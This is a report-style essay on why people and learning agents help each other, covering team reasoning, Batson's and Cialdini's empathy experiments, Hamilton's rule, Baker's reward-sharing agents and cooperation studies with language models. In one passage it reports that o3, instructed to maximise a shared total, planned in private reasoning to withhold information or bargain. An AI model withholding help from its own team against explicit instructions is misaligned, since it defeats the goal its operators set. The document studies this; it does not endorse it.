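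*Collective rationality in interactive decisions* describes two experiments that went beyond Hi-Lo, one using stories about everyday situations and the other using abstract games. In both, most players preferred the strategies that team reasoning recommends. This supports the view that people can aim at what is best for a group, but it doesn't show that they do so in every game. Sugden cites experiments on coordination in which team reasoning predicted people's choices well in some games and badly in others.

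A game can separate the explanations more clearly. Suppose two players each choose Red, Green or Blue, and both always get the same reward, shown below.

| | B: Red | B: Green | B: Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: Red** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **A: Green** | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| **A: Blue** | 0 | 8 | 8 |

A player who thinks that her partner will choose at random expects about 3.3 from Red and 5.3 from either of the others, so she avoids Red. Caring about her partner doesn't change this, because it multiplies all the rewards by the same amount. Team reasoners choose Red, but a player who simply goes for the biggest number might too, so even this test would need to be combined with evidence about how people chose.

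Rabin cites a survey of other experiments, in which people decided once how much to contribute to a public good. Most would have gained by giving almost nothing, but in most of the experiments they gave between 40% and 60% of the amount that would have been best for the group. They were much less willing to contribute if they thought others weren't doing their share. This counts against the idea that cooperators usually act for the group whatever they expect of others, and fits both Sugden's demand for assurance and Rabin's account of kindness.

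Sugden also cites experiments in which one person moved first and the other responded. The second person's choice depended partly on options that the first had already ruled out. A person who cared only about the final rewards would have ignored those options, so at least some people respond to what others chose not to do. This is evidence against the simplest social preferences, but it doesn't decide between Rabin's theory and Sugden's, because players in both would consider the other person's intentions.

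## What human and animal helping suggests

We can rarely tell from a helpful act alone why somebody did it. Psychologists have tried to find out by giving people another way to get what a selfish helper would want. Someone who comforts a crying child only because the noise upsets her should be just as content to leave the room. If she stays when leaving is easy, she probably wants something other than to escape the noise.

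### Empathy and easy escape

The psychologist Batson (2009) argues in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* that people sometimes want another person's welfare for its own sake. He thinks this desire can come from empathic concern, an emotion such as sympathy or compassion that we feel for someone in need. His empathy-altruism hypothesis allows for selfish motives too, so one clear case of unselfish help would support it. Egoists think that everyone ultimately acts for their own benefit, so they have to explain every case of helping as selfish.

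*Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* (Miyazono and Inarimori, 2021) describes a 1978 experiment on whether empathy leads people to help. Participants swallowed a capsule with no active ingredient. The researchers told some of them that it would relax them and others that it would arouse them. Participants then heard an invented news report about Katie Banks, who was struggling after her parents died in an accident. The researchers asked some participants to imagine how Katie felt and others to notice the broadcasting techniques. Participants who imagined her feelings and expected the capsule to relax them were the most willing to help. Those who imagined her feelings but expected the capsule to arouse them helped less, probably because they blamed the capsule for their emotion.

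Empathy therefore seems to make people help, but they might do it to relieve their own discomfort. Batson and his colleagues tested this in a 1981 experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*. Students watched a recording of a young woman called Elaine, who pretended to receive electric shocks at random intervals while she performed a task. The students thought they were watching her live. After two trials, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked each student to take her place.

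The researchers varied two things. Some students would have to watch eight more trials if they refused, while others could leave. Each student also read a questionnaire, supposedly filled out by Elaine, that showed values and interests either very similar to the student's own or very different. The researchers expected students to feel more empathy for Elaine when she seemed similar to them.

If students help only to end their own distress, they should help less when they can leave. Students who thought Elaine was different from them were less likely to help when leaving was easy, but those who thought she was similar were not.

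Batson's group ran six experiments of this kind, and one had a different result. When the researchers described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", even students who reported a good deal of empathy behaved as egoists would predict. We would also expect this of people whose concern for others is real but limited, because a strong enough shock raises c, the helper's own loss, above αb, the value the helper puts on the other person's benefit.

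An egoist can reply that leaving the room doesn't end the distress. If you walked out on your mother when she was in trouble, you would keep thinking about her. Perhaps the students who felt for Elaine expected the same and saw helping as the only way to feel better. Stocks and colleagues (2009) tested this by varying how easily people thought they could stop thinking about the victim. People who felt more empathy were still more likely to help, even when they expected to forget quickly. Relief from distress therefore explains these results poorly, though other selfish motives remain possible.

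### Help when nobody will know

People may also help because they would look bad if they didn't, especially when the victim obviously deserves sympathy. In 1986, Fultz and colleagues varied both empathy and the chance that anyone would learn of the participant's decision. Empathy increased helping either way, which supported Batson's view. But the two experiments had only 22 and 32 participants, as Yamamoto and Hashimoto (2026) point out, so they could easily have missed an effect of others finding out.

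Researchers repeated the second experiment on a much larger scale in 2024. They called the replication partially successful, but Yamamoto and Hashimoto count it as a failure. Experiments usually try to produce empathy by asking people to imagine how the victim feels. Yamamoto and Hashimoto cite a combined analysis of earlier studies which found that this doesn't reliably make people more concerned than giving them no such instruction. Experiments like the one about Katie Banks may work partly because the comparison group is focused on something else, such as broadcasting techniques.

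Yamamoto and Hashimoto tried another method with 100 Japanese students, who each divided 500 yen with a partner in a Dictator Game. The partners were fictitious. Some students heard that their partner had just lost 400 yen of a 500-yen attendance fee in a lottery. Some also heard that the partner would learn the size of the gift and the giver's room number. The others heard that the partner didn't know who they were or that a game was taking place. The table shows the average gift in yen.

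| What the partner would learn | Partner lost 400 yen | Partner lost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The gift and the giver's room number | 318 | 192 |
| Nothing about the giver or the game | 210 | 229 |

Students gave more to an unlucky partner only if the partner could identify them. Yamamoto and Hashimoto conclude that people respond to misfortune out of concern for their reputation, not from unconditional altruism.

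The evidence for this is shaky. The experiment had fewer than the 128 participants planned, and its checks suggest that the manipulations may not have worked. Students who heard of a loss reported no more empathic concern than the others, and those whom the partner could identify reported no more interest in how they came across. Yamamoto and Hashimoto suspect that the questionnaire missed real differences. Alternatively, the loss may have changed what seemed fair. An unlucky partner had 100 yen left, while the giver had a fee of 500 yen besides the money to be shared, so a gift of 450 would have left both with 550.

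Some students were also more generous than the averages suggest. Among anonymous students, 7 of 27 gave an unlucky partner more than half of the money, compared with 2 of 25 when the partner had lost nothing. The anonymous students gave away over 40% on average, to someone who supposedly didn't know they existed. Reputation may explain the extra money for unlucky partners, but it doesn't easily explain these gifts.

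However, no experimenter can promise complete secrecy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that people help because they believe God is watching and will punish them if they don't, and a sealed envelope doesn't rule this out.

### Feeling at one with the other person

All these selfish explanations treat the helper and the person in need as separate. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues question this assumption in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997). They argue that when we are close to someone or take that person's perspective, we come to see part of ourselves in them. If so, helping them is partly a way of helping ourselves. This would support the view that kindness rests on a shared reward, because the helper would treat the other's good as her own.

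They also criticise Batson for ruling out selfish motives one at a time, in different situations. If one experiment shows that guilt doesn't explain helping and another shows that sadness doesn't, sadness could still have motivated help in the first and guilt in the second. Cialdini and colleagues therefore measured several motives at once.

In their first study, 90 students each described a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close family member. They imagined that this person had just been evicted and chose how much help to give, from nothing to a rent-free home. The researchers scored each choice by how great a sacrifice other students thought it was, with a highest score of 8.3. Participants also rated their empathic concern and their "oneness" with the person, both on scales up to 7. For oneness, they picked one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles to represent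 the relationship and rated how far they would use the word "we" to describe it.

| Person evicted | Help offered | Empathic concern | Oneness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near stranger | 1.20 | 3.04 | 1.52 |
| Acquaintance | 4.13 | 4.36 | 3.16 |
| Good friend | 6.63 | 4.21 | 4.52 |
| Close family member | 6.89 | 4.50 | 4.57 |

Students offered a good friend much more help than an acquaintance. They felt no more empathic concern for the friend, but their sense of oneness with the other person rose along with the help they offered.

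The statistical analysis led to the same conclusion. Students with more empathic concern offered more help, even after the researchers allowed for sadness and distress. But once they also allowed for oneness, empathic concern no longer predicted help. Oneness by itself accounted for 30% of the variation in help, and empathic concern by itself for less than 0.5%.

A second study asked 74 students about a person who had died and left two children without a home. A third asked 263 students about someone who had been evicted, had died and left orphans, or just needed to make a phone call. The pattern was the same in every situation, though weaker. Oneness by itself accounted for 8% to 14% of the variation, and empathic concern by itself for less than 1.5%.

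These studies measured what students said they would do, not whether they actually helped. The measure of oneness is a bigger problem. We may merge with a sister more than with a stranger, but we also love her, feel obliged to her and expect her to help us in return. Someone with any of these motives would probably also choose overlapping circles and say "we". The studies show that people offer more help in close relationships, but they can't easily separate the effect of a merged self from that of the other things that make a relationship close.

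### The dispute over oneness

Batson and his colleagues replied the same year with two experiments designed to avoid what they saw as faults in this method. They used the overlapping circles, asked participants how similar the other person was to them, and compared participants' ratings of themselves and the other person on a list of traits. This time, empathy clearly contributed to helping.

Cialdini's group argued in *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping* that Batson had not measured the other motives properly. They used new data and reanalyses to defend their view that overlap between self and other explains costly help. They thought empathy alone leads to superficial help at best. In *The effects of perspective taking on motivations for helping*, Maner, Luce and colleagues again found that people who felt more empathic concern helped more, but after allowing for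 a range of other motives, they concluded that there was "still no evidence for altruism".

Many of the earlier experiments were small, but a study by McAuliffe and colleagues (2018), with 680 online participants and a plan registered in advance, strongly supported the link between empathy and helping. This doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides accept that empathic people help more and disagree about why.

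### Does the helper see one person or two?

Part of the dispute is about what "merging" means. Two mugs from the same factory may be exactly alike, but if you break one you still have the other. Philosophers call the mugs qualitatively identical, because they have the same qualities, but not numerically identical, because there are two of them. A woman of 30 who saves money for herself at 70 has very different qualities from her older self but is numerically the same person, so her saving is selfish.

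Merging would therefore make help selfish only if the helper thought that she and the other person were one and the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that none of the measures in this dispute shows that helpers think this. A woman may choose two heavily overlapping circles to represent her marriage, but she still knows whether she or her spouse has a toothache.

The philosopher May argues that the merging explanation fails for conceptual reasons, whatever the experiments find. If merging means that the helper believes she exists in two bodies, ordinary helpers would have to be delusional. Cialdini and colleagues deny meaning this and say that people merge identities as concepts without confusing their bodies, so someone whose friend stubs a toe may wince without feeling the pain in her own foot. May also considers whether the helper could be unsure where one person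 ends and the other begins. He doubts that people can represent others this way, and thinks that helping someone requires seeing them as someone else.

Miyazono and Inarimori try to defend merging by interpreting it as group identification. They suggest that when we feel for someone, we come to see them as one of "us". The helper then wants to improve the other person's welfare because it is part of *our* welfare. They call this motive altruistic at the level of the individual, since the helper isn't acting for her own separate good, and egoistic at the level of the group.

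This is close to Bacharach's theory of team reasoning, in which a person who identifies with a group takes its payoff as her aim. It is also the most plausible way to connect kindness with shared reward, because the helper sees the other person's good as part of a good they have in common. She doesn't have to receive any of the other's reward or mistake the other for herself.

The experiments don't show that empathy has to work this way, though. Students may have been more willing to help Elaine when she resembled them because they saw her as one of their own kind, or because similarity made her easier to understand and like. Refusals to take painful shocks are also hard to explain under a strong form of the theory. If the victim faced the same shocks as the volunteer would and was more sensitive to them, swapping places would have reduced the pair's total pain, so anyone who cared only about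 that total should have volunteered. In that case, students who felt empathy but refused must have given extra weight to their own pain, or stopped thinking of the pair as "us" when helping meant taking painful shocks.

### Learning on another person's behalf

Brain studies might seem to avoid these questions about what people say and do. Suppose a scanner showed the same activity in one part of your brain when you won money and when a stranger did. Would this show that you and the stranger share a reward?

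If the same brain signal appeared when you won money and when a stranger did, it would suggest that your brain processes both events in a similar way. But you could be pleased for the stranger, imagining what you would do with the money, or just noticing that somebody had won. The signal might also appear in someone tracking a rival's winnings in order to reduce them. The role-swapping agents of Morri and colleagues showed that an agent can use one estimate of another's reward both to help and to harm. To find out whether the stranger's gain mattered to you, a researcher would also have to test whether you would give something up for it.

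Lockwood and colleagues (2016) had participants learn by trial and error which of two options was better for an anonymous person. How quickly participants learned was related to how much they deliberately imagined what others were feeling. *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* tested this finding in three experiments with 1,188 participants, who learned on behalf of real people in need, and did not replicate it. Changing how much empathy participants felt, or whether others would judge them, also made no difference to their learning.

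The three later experiments didn't measure brain activity, and learning what helps someone is different from wanting to help them. A nurse can learn a patient's needs quickly because she is good at her job, and a devoted friend can keep choosing bad presents.

### Children and other primates

Young children and nonhuman primates also help, and they are much less likely than adults to be following a moral theory. Batson (2009) thinks much of this help probably doesn't come from empathy. Some of it may not be altruistic, and some may be altruistic but have another source. His hypothesis allows both, because he doesn't claim that empathy is the only source of unselfish motives.

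Suppose a toddler picks up a pen that an adult has dropped and hands it back, with no reward or praise. She may want the adult to have the pen, enjoy joining in, or like putting things back where they belong. Any of these motives would lead her to help without a share of the result, so her help counts against the claim that helpers must receive part of what they produce. It doesn't show whether she cares about the adult's welfare.

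A researcher could separate these motives by having the adult want the pen to stay on the floor. A child who cared about what the adult wanted would leave it there, while one who just liked returning things would still pick it up. A researcher could try a similar test with a chimpanzee, although it would be harder to make sure the animal understood what the person wanted.

### Why helping evolved

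Evolution can explain why people are inclined to help, but explaining how a motive arose is different from describing it. Hunger exists because animals that ate survived to have offspring, but a hungry person wants food rather than offspring.

In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed how a tendency to help relatives could evolve even if it left the helper with fewer offspring. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours an act of help if

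rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative has inherited a copy of the same gene. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose an animal loses one offspring by helping, and the relative gains three. Selection favours the help between siblings, because 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 is more than 1, but not between cousins, because 3 × 1/8 is only 0.375.

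This looks like the rule that an agent helps when αb is greater than c, but α describes what the agent values, while r describes its ancestry. The two can differ widely. A couple may value an unrelated adopted child's life above their own, while two brothers may care nothing for each other. A bird doesn't need any idea of relatedness to feed its chicks, as long as it reliably feeds whatever is in its nest.

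Cialdini and colleagues use Hamilton's theory to argue that apparently selfless help may be selfish, because the recipient may carry some of the helper's genes. They suggest that we detect relatives by cues such as kinship, familiarity and similarity, and that these same cues make us feel at one with people. But even if our concern for a brother evolved because brothers share genes, we may simply want him to get well when he is ill.

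Their results fit an evolutionary prediction that closeness should matter most when someone's survival might be at risk, since it mattered more in serious situations. In the third study, the average score for help with a phone call rose only from 0.80 for a near stranger to 1.55 for a close family member. For an eviction, it rose from 1.77 to 6.95. But the comparison is a little unfair, because a person who needs a phone usually has no use for the most demanding kinds of help.

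Students were not significantly more willing to help a close family member than a good friend in any of the three studies. This result is harder to explain by relatedness alone, because friends are not usually relatives. Perhaps friends trigger the same cues that help us recognise family, or perhaps people help friends because friends depend on each other.

Biologists call this dependence fitness interdependence: one animal's chances of surviving and reproducing depend on how another does. For example, if two unrelated birds feed side by side and watch for hawks, the death of one makes the other more likely to be caught. If each extra offspring's worth of success for one bird adds 0.4 to the other's, an act that reduces the helper's success by 1 and raises its neighbour's by 3 brings the helper back 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Selection can therefore favour the act even though the birds are unrelated.

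This is the closest thing in evolution to a shared reward signal, because each bird in effect receives a fixed share of the other's success, though it doesn't need to know this. Such sharing may well be part of why animals and people came to help each other.

Helping can extend beyond the conditions in which it evolved. Batson suggests that our empathy for strangers extends from parents' care for their young, rather than being a response to people who resemble us. If he is right, a tendency that evolved because children carry their parents' genes can lead someone to comfort a stranger with whom she shares no ancestry, income or plans, even if she gains nothing by it.

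### Which acts people call kind

When people judge how kind an act is, they give more weight to what the helper gives up than a theory of shared reward would suggest. In one survey, more than 16,000 people in the United States and Britain rated over 1,000 acts, from holding a door open to donating a kidney. They rated acts as kinder when they did more good and, among acts that did the same amount of good, when the helper gave up more. This second finding held after the researchers allowed for how the helper and the recipient were related.

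One reason may be that the more a helper gives up to provide a given benefit, the more she must care about the other person. If someone gives up 5 for another person to gain 10, and has no other motive, her α must be at least 0.5. If she gives up 9, it must be at least 0.9. But this doesn't explain why people judged acts with larger benefits to be kinder, since giving up 5 for someone to gain 50 requires an α of only 0.1. They seem to consider both how much good an act does and how much the helper cares.

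Self-interest may explain why we admire people who give up a lot to help others. According to the paper that reports the survey, we look for friends and partners who will share what they have with us, and someone who makes a large sacrifice to help is a good prospect. But this tells us little about why the helper did it. A woman who donates a kidney may impress everyone she knows and still have done it only for the patient.

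If the pattern also holds for acts that benefit the helper, we should think an act less kind when the helper shares in the benefit. A man who repairs the roof of a house he shares with his neighbour is being useful and cooperative, but he would seem kinder if the roof sheltered only the neighbour.

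## Whether cooperation lasts when the sharing of reward ends

Researchers can learn more about why learning agents cooperate by training them with a shared reward and then letting each keep its own. Similarly, a man who repairs the roof he shares with his neighbour may do it to keep himself dry or because he cares whether she is dry too. We would learn more about his motive if he moved out and her roof leaked again.

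### What a shared reward selects

Training on a shared reward strengthens whatever behaviour raised that reward, regardless of the agent's reasons for it. An agent can therefore learn to obtain a shared reward without valuing it.

Suppose we train two agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each trains with a copy of itself, and both it and the copy receive the average of their rewards. The first agent learns to always cooperate, while the second learns tit-for-tat. Both cooperate in every round of training and receive 3 each time, so their records are identical. Each then plays ten rounds with a new agent that always defects.

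| Agent | Agent's own reward | Stranger's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 50 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 9 | 14 |

More practice with copies would not have revealed the difference. If we had included such strangers in training and kept the shared reward, training would have favoured the first agent, because a total of 50 is more than 23. Training with a shared reward can therefore produce an agent that lets itself be exploited.

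Even for the first agent, it is unclear whether it learned to pursue the pair's total reward or just to press the left-hand button. We could test this by swapping the buttons and showing the agent the new payoffs. It would switch to the right-hand button if it pursued the total reward, but not if it had only learned to press the left-hand one.

Whether cooperation lasts also depends on whether the agents keep learning after the sharing ends. An agent that has stopped learning keeps its policy, so it may go on cooperating indefinitely. If training continues on each agent's own reward, it will reinforce defection wherever defection yields more reward.

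### Random and uncertain sharing

Baker (2020) ran an early test of whether cooperation outlasts sharing in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*. At the start of each training episode, Baker randomly divided the agents into groups and drew new reward shares within each group. Each agent's shares form one row of a matrix, and dividing them by their sum makes the row add up to 1. For example, if A draws 0.9 for its own reward and 0.6 for B's, its shares become 0.6 and 0.4.

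| | Share of A's original reward | Share of B's original reward |
|---|---|---|
| **A receives** | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **B receives** | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Baker used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets −2. Cooperating always lowers a player's original reward by 2 and raises the other's by 4, so in a single round it is worthwhile if α is above 1/2. With the shares above, A's α is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and B's is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so A does best to cooperate and B to defect.

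Each agent saw only its own inaccurate report of the shares in the true matrix, and a measure of how inaccurate the report might be. One agent might know almost exactly how the two were related while the other knew almost nothing. An agent with a poor report could learn from its partner's behaviour, because a partner that cooperated had probably seen evidence that they were in the same group.

In the test, Baker let each agent keep all of its own reward and left it no uncertainty about this. Agents trained only on their own rewards defected. Agents trained with random, uncertain sharing of rewards cooperated with each other and retaliated against a program that always defected. These results are averages over ten independent training runs.

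Baker then varied what the agents knew in training:

| Training | With a copy of itself | With a partner that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | Defects | Defects |
| Random shares, both agents get the same report | Defects | Defects |
| Random shares, different reports of equal reliability | Cooperates | Often keeps cooperating |
| Random shares, different reports of different reliability | Cooperates | Retaliates |

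The last two kinds of agent look alike when they play with copies of themselves, but one is much easier to exploit. When both agents had the same report, neither could learn anything about the shares from the other's moves, and reciprocity never appeared.

Reciprocity also never appeared when agents in a group shared their rewards equally and were certain of it. An agent that is sure of equal sharing does best to cooperate whatever its partner does, and one that is sure of no sharing does best to defect in each round, so neither has much reason to watch its partner. A team reward provides equal sharing, which here prepared agents worst for a game without sharing.

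### What the agents had learned

The agents in Baker's experiment kept cooperating after reward sharing ended, but this doesn't show that they valued each other's reward. During training, each game had a 10% chance of ending after every round. Under grim trigger, a selfish player in this game will keep cooperating if it weights the next round at least (4 − 2)/(4 − 0) = 0.5 relative to the current one, so patient self-interest was enough to sustain cooperation. The sharing may only have helped the agents find an equilibrium that selfish learners usually miss. In the test, the agents knew which round they were in but not which would be the last, so we can't tell whether they would have cooperated with nothing to gain later.

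The agents had probably also gone without shared reward during training, as they did in the test. Baker chose the group sizes at random from all the possible ones, and two agents can only be in the same group or in separate ones, so they would have shared no reward in about half of their training episodes, though they usually weren't certain of it.

Some agents learned to respond to how others had treated third parties. Baker had three agents take turns playing in pairs while all of them watched, then replaced one with a program that always cooperated or always defected. The tested agent sat out until the last round, when it played the program for the first time. Agents trained while uncertain about how rewards were shared defected more often against the defector than against the cooperator. Agents trained only on their own rewards, or knowing exactly how rewards were shared, did not learn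 to distinguish the two programs.

In another game, Prisoner's Buddy, five agents each choose a partner or sit out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 each. If a choice isn't returned, the chooser loses 2 and the agent it chose gains 1. Selfish learners formed no pairs and earned nothing. Agents trained with random sharing formed pairs that usually lasted most of the episode, even though an agent could sometimes gain by leaving its partner for another agent.

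Lasting cooperation was less benign in Oasis, a simulated world with enough food for only two of its three agents. Agents receive a reward of 1 for each step they survive and lose 100 when they die, and they can attack each other. After training with uncertain sharing, two agents often joined forces to keep the third away from the food. In some cases, one agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. The group still had fewer deaths and a higher average reward than selfish learners. As in the earlier example, A and B harmed C, but here they no longer shared a reward.

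Later work suggests that sharing reward mattered mainly because it gave the agents varied partners. Weis and colleagues' selfish learners came to cooperate without any sharing after practising with a mixture of partners. Baker reported that training was better at producing reputations when some of the shares were negative, so that agents sometimes gained from each other's losses. If agents learn reciprocity by meeting both allies and opponents, those trained with a permanent team reward meet too few opponents to learn it well.

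### Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

A team can also fail with new partners while everyone still shares the same reward. Suppose two kitchen robots can pass plates to each other in ten equally good ways, and each pair that trains together settles on one of them. If we then pair robots from two separately trained teams, their methods will match only one time in ten. The rest of the time they drop the plates, even though both may be trying to get dinner served.

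Zero-shot coordination is success with a new partner without any practice together. Researchers usually train teams through self-play, in which agents practise only with copies of themselves or the same teammates. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) cites earlier research in which agents won every game in self-play but none with new partners.

The most common remedy is to vary the partners that agents train with. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) describes agents trained by self-play as rigid and reviews several ways to make them more flexible, including practice with a population of other agents. Another method, off-belief learning, discourages agents from reading private signals into each other's moves. In *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (2025), Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues extended the cooking game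 Overcooked to groups of up to five agents, where some had trained together and others were strangers. Agents that had practised with separately trained partners were better than self-play agents at working with their own team and the strangers at the same time.

An agent can also adapt to a partner without further training. *CooT* (2025) presents a system that adjusts its play using its record of recent episodes with that partner.

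Agents don't always need such help. In the tests in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, agents with different abilities had to work together. Ordinary independent learners worked with new teammates about as well as agents that had trained with changing teammates.

These methods improve coordination between agents that already want the same outcome. We can't infer from them how an agent trained on a team reward would treat a partner whose interests conflict with its own. Baker argues that if agents have met only cooperators, we have no guarantee of how they will behave when somebody defects.

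### Language models with a common goal

In most experiments on language models, researchers don't train the model on the game but describe the rules and payoffs in a prompt, and the model replies with a move. A "shared reward" is then usually an instruction to pursue a common total, so the experiment tests whether the model follows that instruction. The ideal experiment would give the same models separate, pooled and opposed payoffs and change nothing else. None of the experiments below does this, though several come close to doing part of it.

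*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and a colleague, 2026) compared two goals for a group of five small language models. Each model started with a store of energy, which it used up by generating text. It could earn more by answering test questions, and it could give energy to the others. A model that ran out stopped until another donated energy to revive it. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own energy in one condition and the total energy of all five in the other. They ran each condition five times, for up to 30 rounds per run.

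| Model | Donations, own goal | Donations, common goal | Earned per unit spent, own goal | Earned per unit spent, common goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0% | 29% | 1.39 | 0.71 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 0% | 3% | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 9% | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 13% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 0% | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The donation columns show the percentage of each model's actions that were donations. Models that never donated under the own-energy goal sometimes donated under the common goal until they ran out of energy themselves. Gemma survived every run under the own-energy goal but ran out of energy at least once in two of the five runs under the common goal.

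These donations were not very effective. Most went to the two largest models, which used far more energy than they earned. Under the common goal, none of the five models earned as much energy as it used, on average. When Hansen and colleagues deducted the same amount of energy from large and small models for each piece of text, no model ran out of energy and none donated under either goal. The models seem to have donated to rescue each other rather than to spread energy evenly.

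Telling agents to pursue a common goal doesn't always work, even when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that each required four pieces of information. Other copies held most of these pieces and could share them without losing anything. The researchers instructed every copy to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system, but each earned money only from the tasks it submitted itself. They tested eight models, with five runs of 20 rounds each.

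To test whether the models were unwilling to cooperate or unable to, the researchers also had software do part of the work. In one version, it made all the requests, so the models mainly had to answer them. In another, it answered every request truthfully, so the models only had to ask for what they needed and submit their tasks. The table shows the number of tasks completed as a percentage of the number a simple cooperative program completed.

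| Model | Model does everything | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when software answered its requests and very badly when its copies had to answer each other's. In about 39% of its private reasoning notes, it planned to withhold information or use it to bargain. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information sent nearly tripled the number of tasks the copies completed, but they still completed only about half as many as the cooperative program. The instruction alone did not make the copies act as if they valued the common total, and a small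 private reward partly made up for this.

A simple preference for withholding doesn't explain o3-mini's results well. The model answered 95% of requests when it did everything itself, but its copies completed far fewer tasks once software made the requests for them. If it simply preferred to withhold, it would have answered few requests even when it did everything itself. All eight models also date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

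### Cooperation without a common goal

Language models can also cooperate without being asked to. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) told models to maximise their own net utility over several rounds and explained that one player's gain was not necessarily another's loss. The models tended to maximise the players' total utility instead of playing the game's equilibrium.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) also told models to maximise their own points, but added that their partner reasoned much as they did. This information could lead them to cooperate even if they don't value their partner's reward. If a player in our Prisoner's Dilemma thinks that her partner will make the same choice as she does with probability q, she expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. She therefore expects more from cooperating when q is above 5/7, or about 71%.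 Critics of this reasoning say that her choice doesn't cause her partner's, so she would still gain by defecting.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people over 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, either with a fixed partner or with a new one each round. People earned an average of 212 with fixed partners and 157 with changing ones. Qwen cooperated every time and earned 300 in both cases. People seem to have cooperated partly because they would meet the same partner again. Qwen's behavior didn't depend on this, which could mean that it had a stable disposition to cooperate or that it ignored who its partner was.

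A model's cooperation does not always carry over to other partners. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites research in which language models cooperated less in repeated games when the other players were different from them. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) links cooperation in simple games to how well teams of models do scientific work. This is some evidence that a disposition to cooperate carries over between tasks, but the link might also be explained by skill at following instructions, which could help with both.

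### Reasoning models and public goods

Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes them more cooperative. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. With all seven in one group, contributing a token leaves the giver about 0.77 tokens worse off and gives the other six 1.37 in total. In a single round, a player therefore contributes only if it values a token for another player at more than 0.56 of a token for itself.

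Before contributing, each copy chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and one where they couldn't. The prompt gave no goal, so the models had to choose their own.

The four models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini averaged 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2, and more than half the time each gave five or fewer. People averaged 18.3 in an earlier experiment that Piedrahita and colleagues used for comparison.

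These figures are not enough to support the claim that reasoning undermines cooperation. When the researchers ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning, its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest level to 11.1 and then 12.6 at the highest. At the highest level, its contributions also varied much more, and nearly 30% of them were five tokens or fewer. The models with and without reasoning also differ in many other aspects of their training.

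### Rivalry between teams

An outside rival gives the members of a team a common interest without giving them the same reward. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) had models play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in a tournament, with repeated meetings, competition between groups, or both. Combining the two increased cooperation, but mainly within groups, and the effect depended on the model. As with Baker's agents in Oasis, players who cooperate well with each other do not necessarily cooperate with outsiders.

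Models sometimes pursue their own advantage without attacking anyone directly. Hansen and colleagues gave five models a cheap way to sabotage jobs. Only one used it, four times in all, when its goal was its own energy. With that goal, however, the models more often advised several others to take the same job, which would have made those others split the payment.

### Training models on team or moral rewards

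Prompting a model can't show what it would learn from a shared reward, so researchers have to train it. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained all the players on one side against opponents without this training, in games such as Avalon, where players have hidden roles and try to work out who is on which side. The trained models got better at social reasoning, but what they learned depended on the reward. They learned to influence other players' votes when the reward explicitly measured that influence. The experiment doesn't show how teammates would treat each other once their interests diverged.

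Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used two kinds of moral reward in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The deontological reward depended on the move itself, while the utilitarian reward depended on the move's consequences, which makes it closer to a shared reward. A model that had learned to play selfishly could unlearn this, and some of the moral strategies carried over to several other simple games.

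Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a trained motive lasts in a new setting, but the new games resembled the training game. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that this similarity makes it hard to prove the model learned anything general. A model could do well in all the games by learning to pick whichever move the prompt presents as cooperative.

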